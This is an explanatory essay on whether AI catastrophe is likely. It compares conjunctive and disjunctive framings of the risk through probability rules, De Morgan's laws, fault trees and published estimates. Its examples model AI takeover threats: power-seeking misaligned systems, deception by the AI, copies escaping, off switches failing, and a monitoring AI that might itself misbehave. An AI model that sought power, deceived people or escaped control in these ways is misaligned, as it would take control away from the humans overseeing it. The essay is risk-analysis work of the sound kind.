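# Is AI catastrophe the default outcome? Conjunctive and disjunctive framings of the risk

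## What are the two ways of describing the risk?

Many AI researchers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity. They disagree widely about how likely this is. Some of the disagreement is about AI itself, such as how hard it is to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Some is about the structure of the argument, and whether catastrophe or survival requires many things to happen together. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* notes that this question often comes up in debates about "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability a person assigns to AI ending in catastrophe.

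Two people, Ruth and Omar, have read the same news about AI. Companies are competing to build AI systems more capable than any human. Nobody has a fully reliable way to give such systems the goals their developers intend. Tests catch some faults but miss others. Governments have started to regulate AI, but slowly.

Ruth concludes that catastrophe would take a long series of failures, and that humanity would survive if any one of them didn't happen. Someone would have to build a system able to overpower humanity. The system would have to have harmful goals, the tests would have to miss them, a company would have to release the system, and everyone who then tried to stop it would have to fail.

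Omar concludes that survival would require many things to go right. Researchers have to solve the technical problem in time. The leading company has to adopt their solution even if it costs money, and its rivals have to do the same or hold back. Governments have to avoid making things worse. If any of this goes wrong, the result could be a catastrophe.

Ruth uses the conjunctive framing, in which catastrophe happens only if several conditions all hold. She lists these conditions as stages on the way to catastrophe. Omar uses the disjunctive framing, in which any one of several failures is enough, so he lists the hurdles on the way to a good outcome. He sees many routes, or ways that catastrophe could come about. The names come from logic, and a little logic and probability is enough to see why each list looks so persuasive to the person who wrote it.

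### AND statements and OR statements

A conjunction is an AND statement, true only if every part is true. "Saturday will be dry and my friend will be free" is false if it rains or if the friend has to work. A disjunction is an OR statement, true if at least one part is true. "The bus will break down or the road will flood" is true if either or both happen.

Suppose the chance of a dry Saturday is 70 percent, the chance that the friend is free is 40 percent, and a picnic needs both. Out of 100 such Saturdays, the friend is free on 40. Every picnic falls on one of those 40 days, so the probability of a picnic cannot be above 40 percent, however good the weather. A conjunction is never more probable than its least probable part. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule and describe it as perhaps "the simplest and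 the most basic qualitative law of probability".

The rule gives only an upper limit on the probability of a picnic. The probability is close to that limit of 40 percent if the friend is free mostly on dry days, and lower if the friend is free mostly when it rains. It cannot be lower than 10 percent, because 70 dry days and 40 free days must overlap on at least 10 of 100 Saturdays. From the two separate figures alone, we can conclude only that the probability is between 10 and 40 percent.

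By contrast, an OR statement (a disjunction) is never less probable than its most probable part. "Saturday will be dry or my friend will be free" is true on all 70 dry days, whatever the friend does, and perhaps on others. Its probability is therefore at least 70 percent and could be as high as 100.

Adding a part to an AND statement therefore cannot raise its probability, and adding a part to an OR statement cannot lower it. Each stage that Ruth adds to her list lowers her estimate of the probability of catastrophe or leaves it unchanged, while each route that Omar adds raises his estimate or leaves it unchanged. This happens even if neither of them is biased.

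### Conditional probability

To get beyond floors and ceilings, one has to know how the parts bear on each other. The tool for this is conditional probability: the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Orloff and Bloom, in *Conditional Probability, Independence and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of course notes from MIT, introduce it with three tosses of a fair coin. There are eight equally likely results and only one of them is three heads, so the probability of three heads is 1/8. Now suppose that the first toss has come up heads. Four results remain possible, one of them is still three heads, and the probability has risen to 1/4. In general,

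P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

as long as B is not impossible. In the coin example that is 1/8 divided by 1/2.

The probability of one event given another can change a good deal when the two are swapped. If five coin tosses all came up heads, the first was certainly heads. But if we know only that the first was heads, the probability that all five were heads is 1/16. Similarly, it may be very likely that an AI system that caused a catastrophe had harmful goals, but much less likely that a system with harmful goals will cause a catastrophe. People can easily confuse these two probabilities in conversation.

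### Independence

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. A coin that lands heads today has no bearing on whether a different coin lands heads tomorrow. For independent events, and only for them, the probability of the conjunction is simply the product of the separate probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

The University of Washington's *Independence + Chain Rule* (2026), a lecture for computing students, gives an example of three factory sensors that set off alarms independently of each other, with probabilities of 30, 40 and 50 percent. The probability that all three go off is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6 percent. The probability that all three stay silent is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 percent, so the probability that at least one goes off is 79 percent. Three middling probabilities therefore make it unlikely that all the alarms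 go off but likely that at least one does.

The effect is stronger with longer lists. If ten independent conditions each have a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is about 35 percent. If ten independent routes to some event each have a 10 percent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 65 percent. Someone who finds each item on either list reasonable may well be surprised by the combined probability.

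Independence is a strong assumption, though, and hard to check by eye. For example, if you roll a red die and a blue die, any two of these events are independent: the red die shows 3, the blue die shows 5, and the two add up to 7. But all three can't happen together, because 3 and 5 add up to 8. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1 in 216, when the correct answer is zero. So checking every pair in a list of conditions and finding no connection doesn't show that the whole list is independent.

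More often, independence fails because a shared cause makes several things tend to happen together. Orloff and Bloom give the example of a "fact" that someone hears from several people. It sounds well supported until it turns out that they all heard it from the same source.

The University of Washington lecture has a numerical version with two coins, a fair one and a bent one that lands heads 85 percent of the time. A die roll selects one of the coins with equal probability, and the player tosses it twice without knowing which it is. The chance of heads on either toss is 67.5 percent. Multiplying 67.5 percent by itself gives 45.6 percent, but the true chance of two heads is 48.6 percent, because a head on the first toss is evidence that the coin is the bent one.

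An error of three percentage points hardly matters, but the error grows if the player tosses the same coin ten times. Multiplying together ten chances of 67.5 percent gives about a 2 percent chance of ten heads, while the true figure is about 10 percent. A player who ignores the shared cause is therefore wrong by a factor of five, even though the figure for each single toss was correct.

### The chain rule

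The chain rule gives the probability of a conjunction whether or not its parts are independent. For three events it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and for longer lists it continues in the same way: multiply the probability of each step, taking all the earlier steps as having happened.

Suppose a job applicant has a 50 percent chance of an interview, a 40 percent chance of an offer if there is an interview, and a 90 percent chance of accepting if there is an offer. The probability that the applicant takes the job is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 18 percent. The steps are not independent, since this employer makes no offers without an interview, but multiplying still works if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The applicant's overall chance of an offer, before anyone knows about the interview, is 20 percent. Using that figure instead of the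 40 percent would count the risk of not getting an interview twice and give 9 percent, half the true probability.

The rule also gives the right answer for the unknown coin. The chance of heads is 67.5 percent on the first toss, 72 percent on the second after one head, and about 85 percent on the tenth after nine heads in a row. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives the correct 10 percent. Updating the coin's probabilities takes only arithmetic. Updating is much harder in a forecast about AI, because the forecaster has no formula and has to imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened, then judge how likely the next one is in that world.

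### Ruth and Omar again

Suppose there are five safeguards against catastrophe, and Ruth and Omar agree that each has an even chance of working, independently of the others. There are 32 equally likely combinations of working and failed safeguards. All five fail in one of these, and all five work in another. Ruth thinks one working safeguard is enough to prevent catastrophe, so she puts the risk at 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. Omar thinks all five must work to prevent it, so he puts the risk at 31 in 32, or about 97 percent.

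Ruth and Omar accept the same five probabilities, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. Their results differ because of the 30 combinations in which some safeguards work and others fail. Ruth assumes that one working safeguard is enough, while Omar assumes that all five must work. They therefore disagree about the world and not only about how to describe it, but someone who looked only at their lists or the probabilities they gave each item would miss this disagreement.

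A realistic account would probably combine the two framings. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, an online forum for the effective altruism movement, treats both framings as simplifications. For example, a disaster might follow if two conditions hold together, or if a third holds on its own.

### Two modern examples and two charges

That entry gives one example of each framing from the literature on AI. The conjunctive one comes from Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith lists six conditions, all to hold by 2070:

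1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand how power would help those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
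5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which for Carlsmith means roughly a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to civilisation.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each condition assuming the earlier ones hold, as the chain rule requires, and multiplied these to get about 5 percent. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Anyone who counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe in itself can leave out the sixth condition, but this changes the product little because he gave that condition a probability of 95 percent.

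Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI catastrophe for many years, described the risk disjunctively in a July 2022 post. He wrote that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that humanity avoids ruin only if many separate things go right. On this view, catastrophe is the default outcome. He put the probability of catastrophe within the lifetimes of people now living above 90 percent.

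The choice of framing does not explain the whole gap between 5 or 10 percent and 90 percent. Carlsmith's figure covers only catastrophes by 2070 from AI systems that seek power. Soares's figure has no end date and covers AI systems with the wrong goals, but not deliberate misuse. The two also disagree on many of the underlying questions, including how well institutions will respond to warning signs.

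Each side also accuses the other of a fallacy. People who expect catastrophe accuse sceptics of the multiple-stage fallacy, which means making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying probabilities that are too low. The name goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2016 text *The multiple stage fallacy*. Sceptics accuse people who expect catastrophe of the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman studied and which means judging an AND statement to be more probable than one of its parts.

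## Can the same risk be written both ways?

Both accusations are about how people build their lists, but neither kind of list is logically the right one for AI. Anyone who can describe a risk with an AND statement can also describe it with an OR statement, without changing its meaning or probability.

The rules for doing this are De Morgan's laws, after the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan:

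- "Not (A and B)" means the same as "not A, or not B".
- "Not (A or B)" means the same as "not A, and not B".

If it is false that both Saturday will be dry and my friend will be free, then it will rain or my friend will be busy, or both. If it is false that either the bus will break down or the road will flood, then the bus will keep running and the road will stay clear. So if catastrophe is an AND statement, survival is an OR statement, and the other way round.

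### One risk in four forms

Suppose a forecaster thinks that catastrophe requires three things:

1. Someone builds powerful AI. The probability is 0.8.
2. The AI is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend. The probability is 0.5 if someone builds it.
3. Nobody stops it. The probability is 0.5 if someone builds it and it is misaligned.

These numbers are invented. By the chain rule, the probability of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.2. Out of 100 possible futures, the forecaster expects the following:

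| What happens | Futures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds powerful AI | 20 | Survival |
| Someone builds it and it is aligned | 40 | Survival |
| Someone builds it, it is misaligned, and people stop it | 20 | Survival |
| Someone builds it, it is misaligned, and nobody stops it | 20 | Catastrophe |

By De Morgan's laws, humanity survives if nobody builds powerful AI, if the AI is aligned, or if people stop it. The probability of survival is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the probability of catastrophe is again 0.2.

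The forecaster can also split the 20 bad futures into routes. Perhaps in 10 of them, nobody notices the danger in time. In 6, people notice but the company refuses to switch the system off. In the other 4, people try to switch it off and fail. Catastrophe is now an OR statement with a probability of 0.1 + 0.06 + 0.04, which is still 0.2.

De Morgan's laws turn these routes into a list of hurdles, because humanity survives only if it avoids all three. It avoids the first in 90 futures out of 100, the second in 84 of those 90, and the third in 80 of those 84. Multiplying the three fractions gives a 0.8 chance of survival.

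The three stages and the three hurdles describe the same 100 futures, but a reader who saw only the stages might think that catastrophe takes a lot of bad luck, while one who saw only the hurdles might think that survival takes a lot of good luck.

The method also works for risks that mix the two forms. In the EA Forum entry's example, disaster follows from A and B together or from C alone. The equivalent AND statement is that A or C must hold, and B or C must hold. In general, one can write an OR statement by listing every combination of conditions and joining the ones that lead to catastrophe with OR. To write an AND statement, one takes the other combinations and rules out each of them, joining these denials with AND. Engineers draw these mixed risks as diagrams called fault trees.

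*AI doom is not only disjunctive* describes AI risk as a mixture of this kind. For any single project to cause a catastrophe, its system must have reasons to take over, the developers must fail to align it, it must get access to the outside world, and it must be powerful enough to succeed. For the first project, the post gives these conditions probabilities of 35, 25, 75 and 80 percent, each assuming the ones before it, which multiply to about 5 percent. But there will be many projects, and any of them could cause a catastrophe, so the post puts the overall risk at about 25 percent. If every project carried the same 5 percent risk independently, five or six would bring the total to that figure. According to the post, there will be many more projects than that, but their outcomes will be closely linked and the risk will fall as developers learn.

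### Mary goes shopping

People argued about this well before the current wave of AI. Around 2011, the main organisation warning of AI catastrophe was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its supporters often called their case disjunctive. One of their drafts compared an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes, which can happen in many ways. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and soon far surpasses humans.

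The blogger Alexander Kruel (2011), in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, objected that calling a prediction disjunctive does nothing to support it. His example is the prediction that Mary will buy something at the supermarket, though he says he doesn't even know whether Mary is a human or a dog. One can make the prediction sound likely by saying that she will buy something if she is hungry, or thirsty, or needs a new coffee machine. One can make it sound less likely by saying that she will buy something only if she has money, and has some needs, and the supermarket is open.

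His two versions are not equivalent in De Morgan's sense. Hunger alone isn't enough if the supermarket is closed, and "has some needs" just summarizes the whole first list. A fuller statement would be that Mary buys something if she has money, and the supermarket is open, and she is hungry or thirsty or needs a coffee machine. Adding more things that Mary might need makes the last condition more probable, but the whole prediction can never be more probable than the supermarket being open.

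Kruel makes the same argument about AI. He thinks the many ways a very intelligent machine might destroy humanity share unstated assumptions, above all that such machines are possible and would improve themselves explosively. If the probability of explosive self-improvement is 0.3, a thousand routes that all depend on it cannot have a combined probability above 0.3.

That seems right, but Kruel, who listed such premises in 2012, also argues that defining these ideas precisely would reveal many more requirements and so make catastrophe less probable. Spelling out what a claim involves doesn't make it less likely to be true. It can show that a forecaster overlooked something and so estimated too high, but the newly listed requirements may also be nearly certain, or follow from one another. A presupposition also limits only the routes to catastrophe that depend on it. Carlsmith's six conditions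 do not include explosive self-improvement, so a reader could reject that idea and still accept Carlsmith's argument.

One commenter told Kruel that his question posed "a false dichotomy", because De Morgan's laws turn either form into the other. The commenter is right about the logic but doesn't answer Kruel's point about shared presuppositions, which remain after the conversion. Another commenter more usefully suggested rewriting the argument in conjunctive normal form, an AND statement whose parts are OR statements. In Mary's case, this form lists the money and the open supermarket as separate requirements.

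Another commenter complained that Kruel had shown only that the risk could be conjunctive, without saying what the conditions were. The commenter spent ten minutes listing four conditions, gave each of the first three a probability of at least 98 percent, and said that the fourth was the problem the institute was trying to solve. The list was conjunctive in form, but nearly all the uncertainty was in the fourth condition.

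### Karnofsky and Tallinn count each other's ANDs

Kruel's post also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who wrote that one can rephrase any prediction so that it "sounds like the product of indefinitely many conjunctions". The remark comes from an email to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gave money to the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, were discussing whether the institute's research would be useful, rather than how likely catastrophe is, but they ran into the same difficulty.

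Karnofsky thought that if human-level AI arrived suddenly, it would probably work like Google Maps, calculating and reporting the best course of action and leaving the decision to people. The institute's work on AI that acts by itself would then be irrelevant. Tallinn restated this as a chain: the first such AI would be of this kind, AND it would have no harmful side effects, AND nobody would use it to create a more dangerous kind. He gave the scenario less than a 10 percent chance because of "too many ANDs" alone, and probably less than 1 percent once he considered other evidence.

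Karnofsky had been doing the same to Tallinn. In their phone call he described part of the institute's picture as "just one more assumption you have to make". In his last email he wrote that he thought the usefulness of the institute's work depended on many questionable things, while Tallinn thought the Google Maps scenario did. Kruel's quotation stops before the part about Tallinn, which makes the remark look more one-sided than it was.

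Karnofsky had two other reasons for expecting the institute's work to be useless, and he thought both more likely than the Google Maps scenario. Specialised AI tools might do the same research much better before human-level AI arrived, or the whole way of thinking might be mistaken. The work would be useless if any one of the three possibilities were true. Tallinn could therefore have been right to give the Google Maps scenario less than 1 percent and still have been wrong about the institute.

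Tallinn wrote that only one way of dealing with conjunctions is mathematically correct. Karnofsky doubted that they disagreed about the mathematics, but pointed out that their probabilities were not well defined. Neither could settle the matter by counting the other's assumptions.

### What an incomplete list does

The four forms of the worked example give the same result because each covers all 100 futures. Real lists often leave something out, and the effect of the omission depends on the kind of list.

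Suppose that in 5 of the 40 futures with aligned AI, a small group uses the AI to make a weapon that kills everyone. Catastrophe now happens in 25 futures, and the AI is misaligned in only 20 of them. The product of the three stages is still 0.2, but it is only a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, because catastrophe can happen without the second stage. A list can also leave out a necessary stage, which makes its product too high.

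Carlsmith accepts that catastrophe could occur even if some of his conditions were not met. In the comments on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he mentions that someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. He doubts that such cases make up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5 percent estimate would rise to 10 percent, but he suggests adding only a percentage point or two.

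The same thing happens with hurdles. Some people think that only an aligned AI could protect humanity from the misaligned ones that others would build. They might say that survival requires someone to build powerful AI and align it, and multiply 0.8 by 0.5 to get 0.4. But in the original example humanity also survives in the 20 futures where nobody builds powerful AI and the 20 where people stop a misaligned one. If these futures really are safe, 0.4 is only a lower bound on survival. The true figure is 0.8, so treating 0.4 as the answer would put the risk of catastrophe at 60 percent instead of 20.

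A forecaster who adds up routes can count the same future more than once. The routes in the worked example did not overlap, so adding them gave the right answer. But suppose the forecaster had instead asked how often certain factors contribute to a catastrophe, and found that competition between companies contributes to 12 of the 20 bad futures, deception by the AI to 12, and copies of the AI escaping to 8. Adding these gives 32 percent, when the risk is 20 percent. A list of routes can also be too short, and then even a correct calculation gives too low a figure.

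A commenter on Carlsmith's draft thought it wasn't obvious that one form of breakdown was more likely to mislead than the other. People who see several paths to an outcome, none of them very improbable, may conclude too quickly that the outcome is highly likely.

### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

Even when the list is complete, as in the picnic example, the separate probabilities only limit the combined probability to a range unless we know how the items depend on each other. This also holds for longer lists.

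Suppose three conditions each have a probability of 0.9, so each fails in 10 futures out of 100. If the failures never coincide, at least one fails in 30 futures and all three hold in 70. If the failures always coincide, all three hold in 90. The probability that all three hold is therefore between 0.7 and 0.9. If the conditions are independent, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729.

The conjunction rule gives the upper limit for an AND statement. The lower limit is 1 minus the sum of its parts' chances of failing, or 0 if that sum is more than 1. For an OR statement, the upper limit is the sum of the parts' probabilities, or 1 if that sum is more than 1. If three routes each have a probability of 0.1, the probability of at least one is between 0.1 and 0.3, and it is 0.271 if they are independent. By De Morgan's laws, these figures equal 1 minus the corresponding figures for the three conditions.

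The figure for independent conditions, 0.729, is close to the bottom of the possible range. A shared cause that makes the conditions hold or fail together could raise it by up to 17 percentage points, while no dependence could lower it by more than 3. In a case like this, wrongly assuming independence can therefore make the estimate for the conjunction much too low, but not much too high.

The limits can be informative even when the list of conditions is long. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* warns against concluding that ten conditions are unlikely to hold together when each has a probability of 0.99. The probability that all ten hold is at least 0.9, however they depend on one another. For the three conditions that Kruel's commenter put at 98 percent or more, the probability that all three hold is at least 94 percent.

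The limits are nearly useless when the probabilities are middling. If the forecaster's 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 had each been given without assuming the earlier stages, the probability of catastrophe could have been anything from 0 to 0.5. It is exactly 0.2 only because the second and third figures are conditional.

### What is left to disagree about

The most important remaining disagreement is about which conditions are necessary. One question is whether humanity could survive without ever building an aligned AI. The answer depends on politics and technology, and in the worked example it moves the risk from 20 to 60 percent. Another is whether catastrophe requires an intelligence explosion.

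People can also disagree about how much one step depends on another. The forecaster thought there was an even chance of stopping a misaligned AI. Someone else might think that a company careless enough to build one would probably be careless about monitoring it too, and so give a higher probability that nobody stops it. That would change the result however the risk is written.

Finally, people may give different numbers depending on how the question is framed. Carlsmith's 5 percent risk of catastrophe by 2070 is equivalent to a 95 percent chance of avoiding it. But one commenter on his draft, who thought 5 percent far too low, argued that being 95 percent sure no such disaster would happen seemed "like an awful lot of confidence". Carlsmith took the objection seriously but replied that the evidence and arguments about AI were what mattered.

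To guard against such effects, Carlsmith had added an appendix with shorter versions of his argument, including one about how things could go well. In that version, there is a 35 percent chance that the relevant kind of AI won't be possible and affordable by 2070. If it is, there is a 65 percent chance that safe systems won't be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. If they are much harder, there is an 80 percent chance that the dangerous ones won't cause an existential catastrophe. Together these figures give about a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, which matches his original estimate. Carlsmith chose the numbers to be consistent with that estimate, so the match doesn't independently support it.

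Someone might estimate a 20 percent chance of catastrophe after thinking about the stages that lead to it, and a 50 percent chance of survival after thinking about the hurdles to be cleared. If both estimates are about the same event, at least one must be wrong, because they should add up to 100 percent. De Morgan's laws are enough to show the inconsistency, but deciding which estimate to change requires evidence about AI and about how people judge probabilities.

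## How do engineers model combined failures?

Engineers model risks that mix AND with OR by drawing diagrams called fault trees. These came out of American missile and aerospace programmes in the early 1960s, and the nuclear industry later adopted them. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is a standard reference. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) updated it for NASA.

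### Gates and basic events

The analyst starts with the event to avoid, called the top event, and works backwards in small steps. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a tap that produces no water. Either the tap has failed or no water is reaching it. If no water is reaching it, the analyst asks the same question about the pipe and then about the next valve, rather than jumping straight to a burst main in the street. The analyst stops breaking causes down at what are called basic events, often because data on their frequency already exist.

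Gates connect each event to its causes. An event above an OR gate happens if at least one of its causes does. For example, a valve may be shut because of a hardware fault, a human error or a test. An event above an AND gate happens only if all its causes do. A spacecraft with two fuel cells and a battery loses power only if all three fail.

A small tree for AI catastrophe could look like this:

- AI catastrophe (AND gate: both of the following happen)
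  - A dangerous AI system is running (OR gate: either is enough)
    - A: a company releases a misaligned system
    - B: thieves steal an aligned system and retrain it to do harm
  - Nobody stops it (OR gate: either is enough)
    - C: nobody notices the danger in time
    - D: the off switch does not work

### Cut sets and path sets

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. The AI tree has four minimal cut sets: A with C, A with D, B with C, and B with D. Two failures are therefore enough for a catastrophe, but only if they form one of these pairs. If a company releases a misaligned system and thieves steal another, humanity still survives as long as people notice in time and the off switch works.

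A path set is a set of successes that together guarantee safety. The AI tree has two minimal path sets. Humanity survives if neither A nor B happens, or if neither C nor D happens.

Suppose, using invented figures, that A has a probability of 10 percent, B 2 percent, C 20 percent and D 10 percent, and that all four are independent. The cut sets then have probabilities of 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.2 percent, which add up to 3.6 percent. The true risk is lower, at 3.3 percent, because the cut sets overlap.

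According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, engineers usually add up the probabilities of the cut sets. This works well for machinery, where most failure probabilities are below 10 percent, but badly for the middling probabilities that people often give in debates about AI. If A, B, C and D each had a probability of 50 percent, the probabilities of the four cut sets would add up to 100 percent, while the true risk would be 56 percent.

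The tree also shows which failures matter most. With the first set of figures, ruling out A would cut the risk from 3.3 percent to about 0.6, while ruling out B would cut it only to 2.8.

### The same system from the side of success

Engineers also draw reliability block diagrams, in which each part is a block on a line and the system works if a path of working parts connects one end to the other. Parts in series, one after another on the same line, correspond to an OR gate in a fault tree, because the system fails if any one of them fails. Parts in parallel, on separate lines, correspond to an AND gate, because the system fails only if all of them fail.

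One example in the NASA handbook is a motor fed by two parallel fuel lines, each with two valves in series. If a valve sticks shut, it blocks its line, but the motor keeps running unless the other line is also blocked. The AI tree has the same structure. One line consists of avoiding a misaligned release and avoiding a theft, and the other of noticing the danger and having a working off switch. Humanity survives if both steps in either line succeed. In these terms, Ruth thinks her five safeguards are in parallel, while Omar thinks they are in series.

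Software can convert a block diagram into a fault tree and back, as De Morgan's laws suggest. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that the converted version may be harder to follow.

The same parts can be in parallel for one kind of failure and in series for another. The handbook describes two valves side by side on a mission with two phases. In each phase at least one valve must open, and both must close at the end, so a single valve sticking open can ruin the mission. Each valve has a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing to close each time, and there are four closings, so the risk of a valve sticking open is about 8 in 10,000. The second valve protects against having no flow, but it doubles the risk of being unable to stop the flow, which would be about 4 in 10,000 with only one valve.

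A second AI system that monitors the first could have a similar effect. It gives people another chance to catch misbehaviour, but it might misbehave too.

### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, and a disaster happens only if both fail. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail 1 time in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause that disables both. Out of 100,000 occasions, each safeguard fails on 1,000, and the shared cause accounts for 100 of these. Each safeguard also fails on about 900 other occasions for reasons of its own, and these failures coincide about 8 times. Both safeguards therefore fail on about 108 occasions, or about 1 in 930. The risk is more than ten times as high as with independent failures, although each safeguard is as reliable as before.

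Engineers call the shared fraction of failures, here a tenth, the beta factor. It limits how much extra safeguards of the same kind can reduce the risk. A third safeguard would lower the risk to 1 in a million if all three were independent, but if the shared cause disables all three, the risk is still about 1 in 1,000.

In a fault tree, a shared cause can turn a cut set of several events into a cut set of one. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of several identical valves that could all fail because of the same manufacturing defect. In the AI tree, carelessness at a company could cause both A and C, and would then be enough by itself for a catastrophe. The real safety margin would be smaller than it appears in the tree.

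Shared causes have the opposite effect when every safeguard has to work. If either failure is enough for a disaster, the risk is 1.99 percent with independent safeguards and 1.89 percent when a tenth of the failures are shared. The risk falls because more of the failures happen at the same time.

Ruth and Omar assumed that their five safeguards, each with a 50 percent chance of working, would fail independently. If a tenth of the failures had a cause that disabled all five, Ruth's estimate would rise from about 3 percent to 7, and Omar's would fall from about 97 percent to 96. If every failure had that cause, the safeguards would all work or all fail together. Both estimates would then be 50 percent, and it would not matter whether one working safeguard is enough.

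### Fault trees for AI catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016) drew an early fault tree for AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. They considered only an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses humans. Their top event is a major global catastrophe such as human extinction, and they don't count humanity's loss of control as a catastrophe in itself.

Near the top of the tree, six conditions must all hold. A superintelligence of this kind has to be possible, someone has to build the AI that starts the process, and efforts to contain it have to fail. People also have to fail to give it safe goals, it has to fail to develop safe goals by itself, and people have to be unable to deter it from acting on its unsafe goals.

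The tree has many OR gates further down. For example, someone might build the first AI by creating a new design or by emulating a human brain. Emulating a brain requires scanning it, translating the scan into a digital model, and running the model. Barrett and Baum also added branches labelled "other" for possibilities they had not thought of.

In two places they did not know which gate to draw. Safe goals might require precautions both before launch and while the AI is improving itself, or either might be enough. They labelled these gates "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each version a probability. If each kind of precaution independently has a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals is 25 percent with an AND gate, where both must fail, and 75 percent with an OR gate, where one failure is enough.

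The gates are also easy to mix up. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail or if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but their next sentence restates this with "and". The "and" seems right, since by their definitions either measure alone would be enough to stop the AI from gaining the power to dominate humanity.

They put no probabilities in the tree because they thought many of the values were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. A decade later, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also give no probability of extinction. They object to calculating every kind of risk by multiplying the same set of factors, such as an AI's capability, autonomy and access to other systems. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, but an AI with no autonomy could still help a malicious person do enormous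 harm.

They therefore treat misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, organisational failures and pressure from competitors as separate pathways, each with its own factors. They leave open how to combine the four pathways, because they overlap and affect one another. For instance, competition can weaken the safeguards against the other three.

Sienicki and Sienicki do give a formula for organising the probabilities. Let C be a disaster on the scale of civilisation, and let E be human extinction, permanent disempowerment or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Then

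P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

The last term covers a future without a disaster, in which people gradually hand control to AI systems and lose any way of taking it back. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster, a 20 percent chance that humanity never recovers from it, and a 3 percent chance of a gradual and permanent loss of control. The total risk is then 5 percent, but a forecaster who listed only the stages of a disaster would put it at 2 percent. Carlsmith's condition of a trillion dollars of damage would probably exclude many of these gradual cases.

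They also warn that judging a safety measure by P(E given C) alone can make a useful measure look harmful. Suppose that disasters happen in 100 of 1,000 futures and that humanity recovers in 80 of them. A new safety measure prevents 60 of the disasters that humanity would have survived and 5 of those it would not. The chance of recovering from a disaster falls from 80 percent to 57 percent, because most of the milder disasters no longer happen. But the number of disasters without recovery also falls, from 20 to 15.

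Others are adapting probabilistic risk assessment, the broader practice that includes fault trees. In the traditional version, engineers follow an accident forward from its first event, asking at each step which systems work and which fail. They estimate the probability of each step given the outcomes of the earlier ones, as the chain rule requires, and use fault trees for the steps that are harder to estimate.

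*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) argues that the method needs substantial changes, partly because AI systems adapt to new situations and their internal workings are hard to understand. In the adapted version, assessors trace paths forward from an AI system's features and backward from possible harms. They then place each risk in a broad band, since there is no record of past failures to calculate an exact figure from.

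Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, reviewed the field after a workshop with 22 experts, focusing on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on some kinds of loss of control. They found that most current models assume independence, an assumption they call "rarely justified". For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so an attacker who succeeds at the first step is more likely to succeed at the second.

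Dropping the assumption of independence takes a lot of work. A model with five uncertain quantities has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. One option is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. But an event with ten possible causes, each of which either happens or doesn't, may need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

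### What a fault tree can miss

A fault tree contains only the failures that the analyst considered realistic. Vesely and colleagues explain that much of the analysis depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. Someone studying a faulty telephone could examine only the handset, or include the house wiring or the whole national network. A tree that covers only one AI company will miss a catastrophe that starts at a rival. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk, because they model just a few scenarios. An analyst can add an "other" branch as a reminder of the missing scenarios, but nobody knows what probability to give it.

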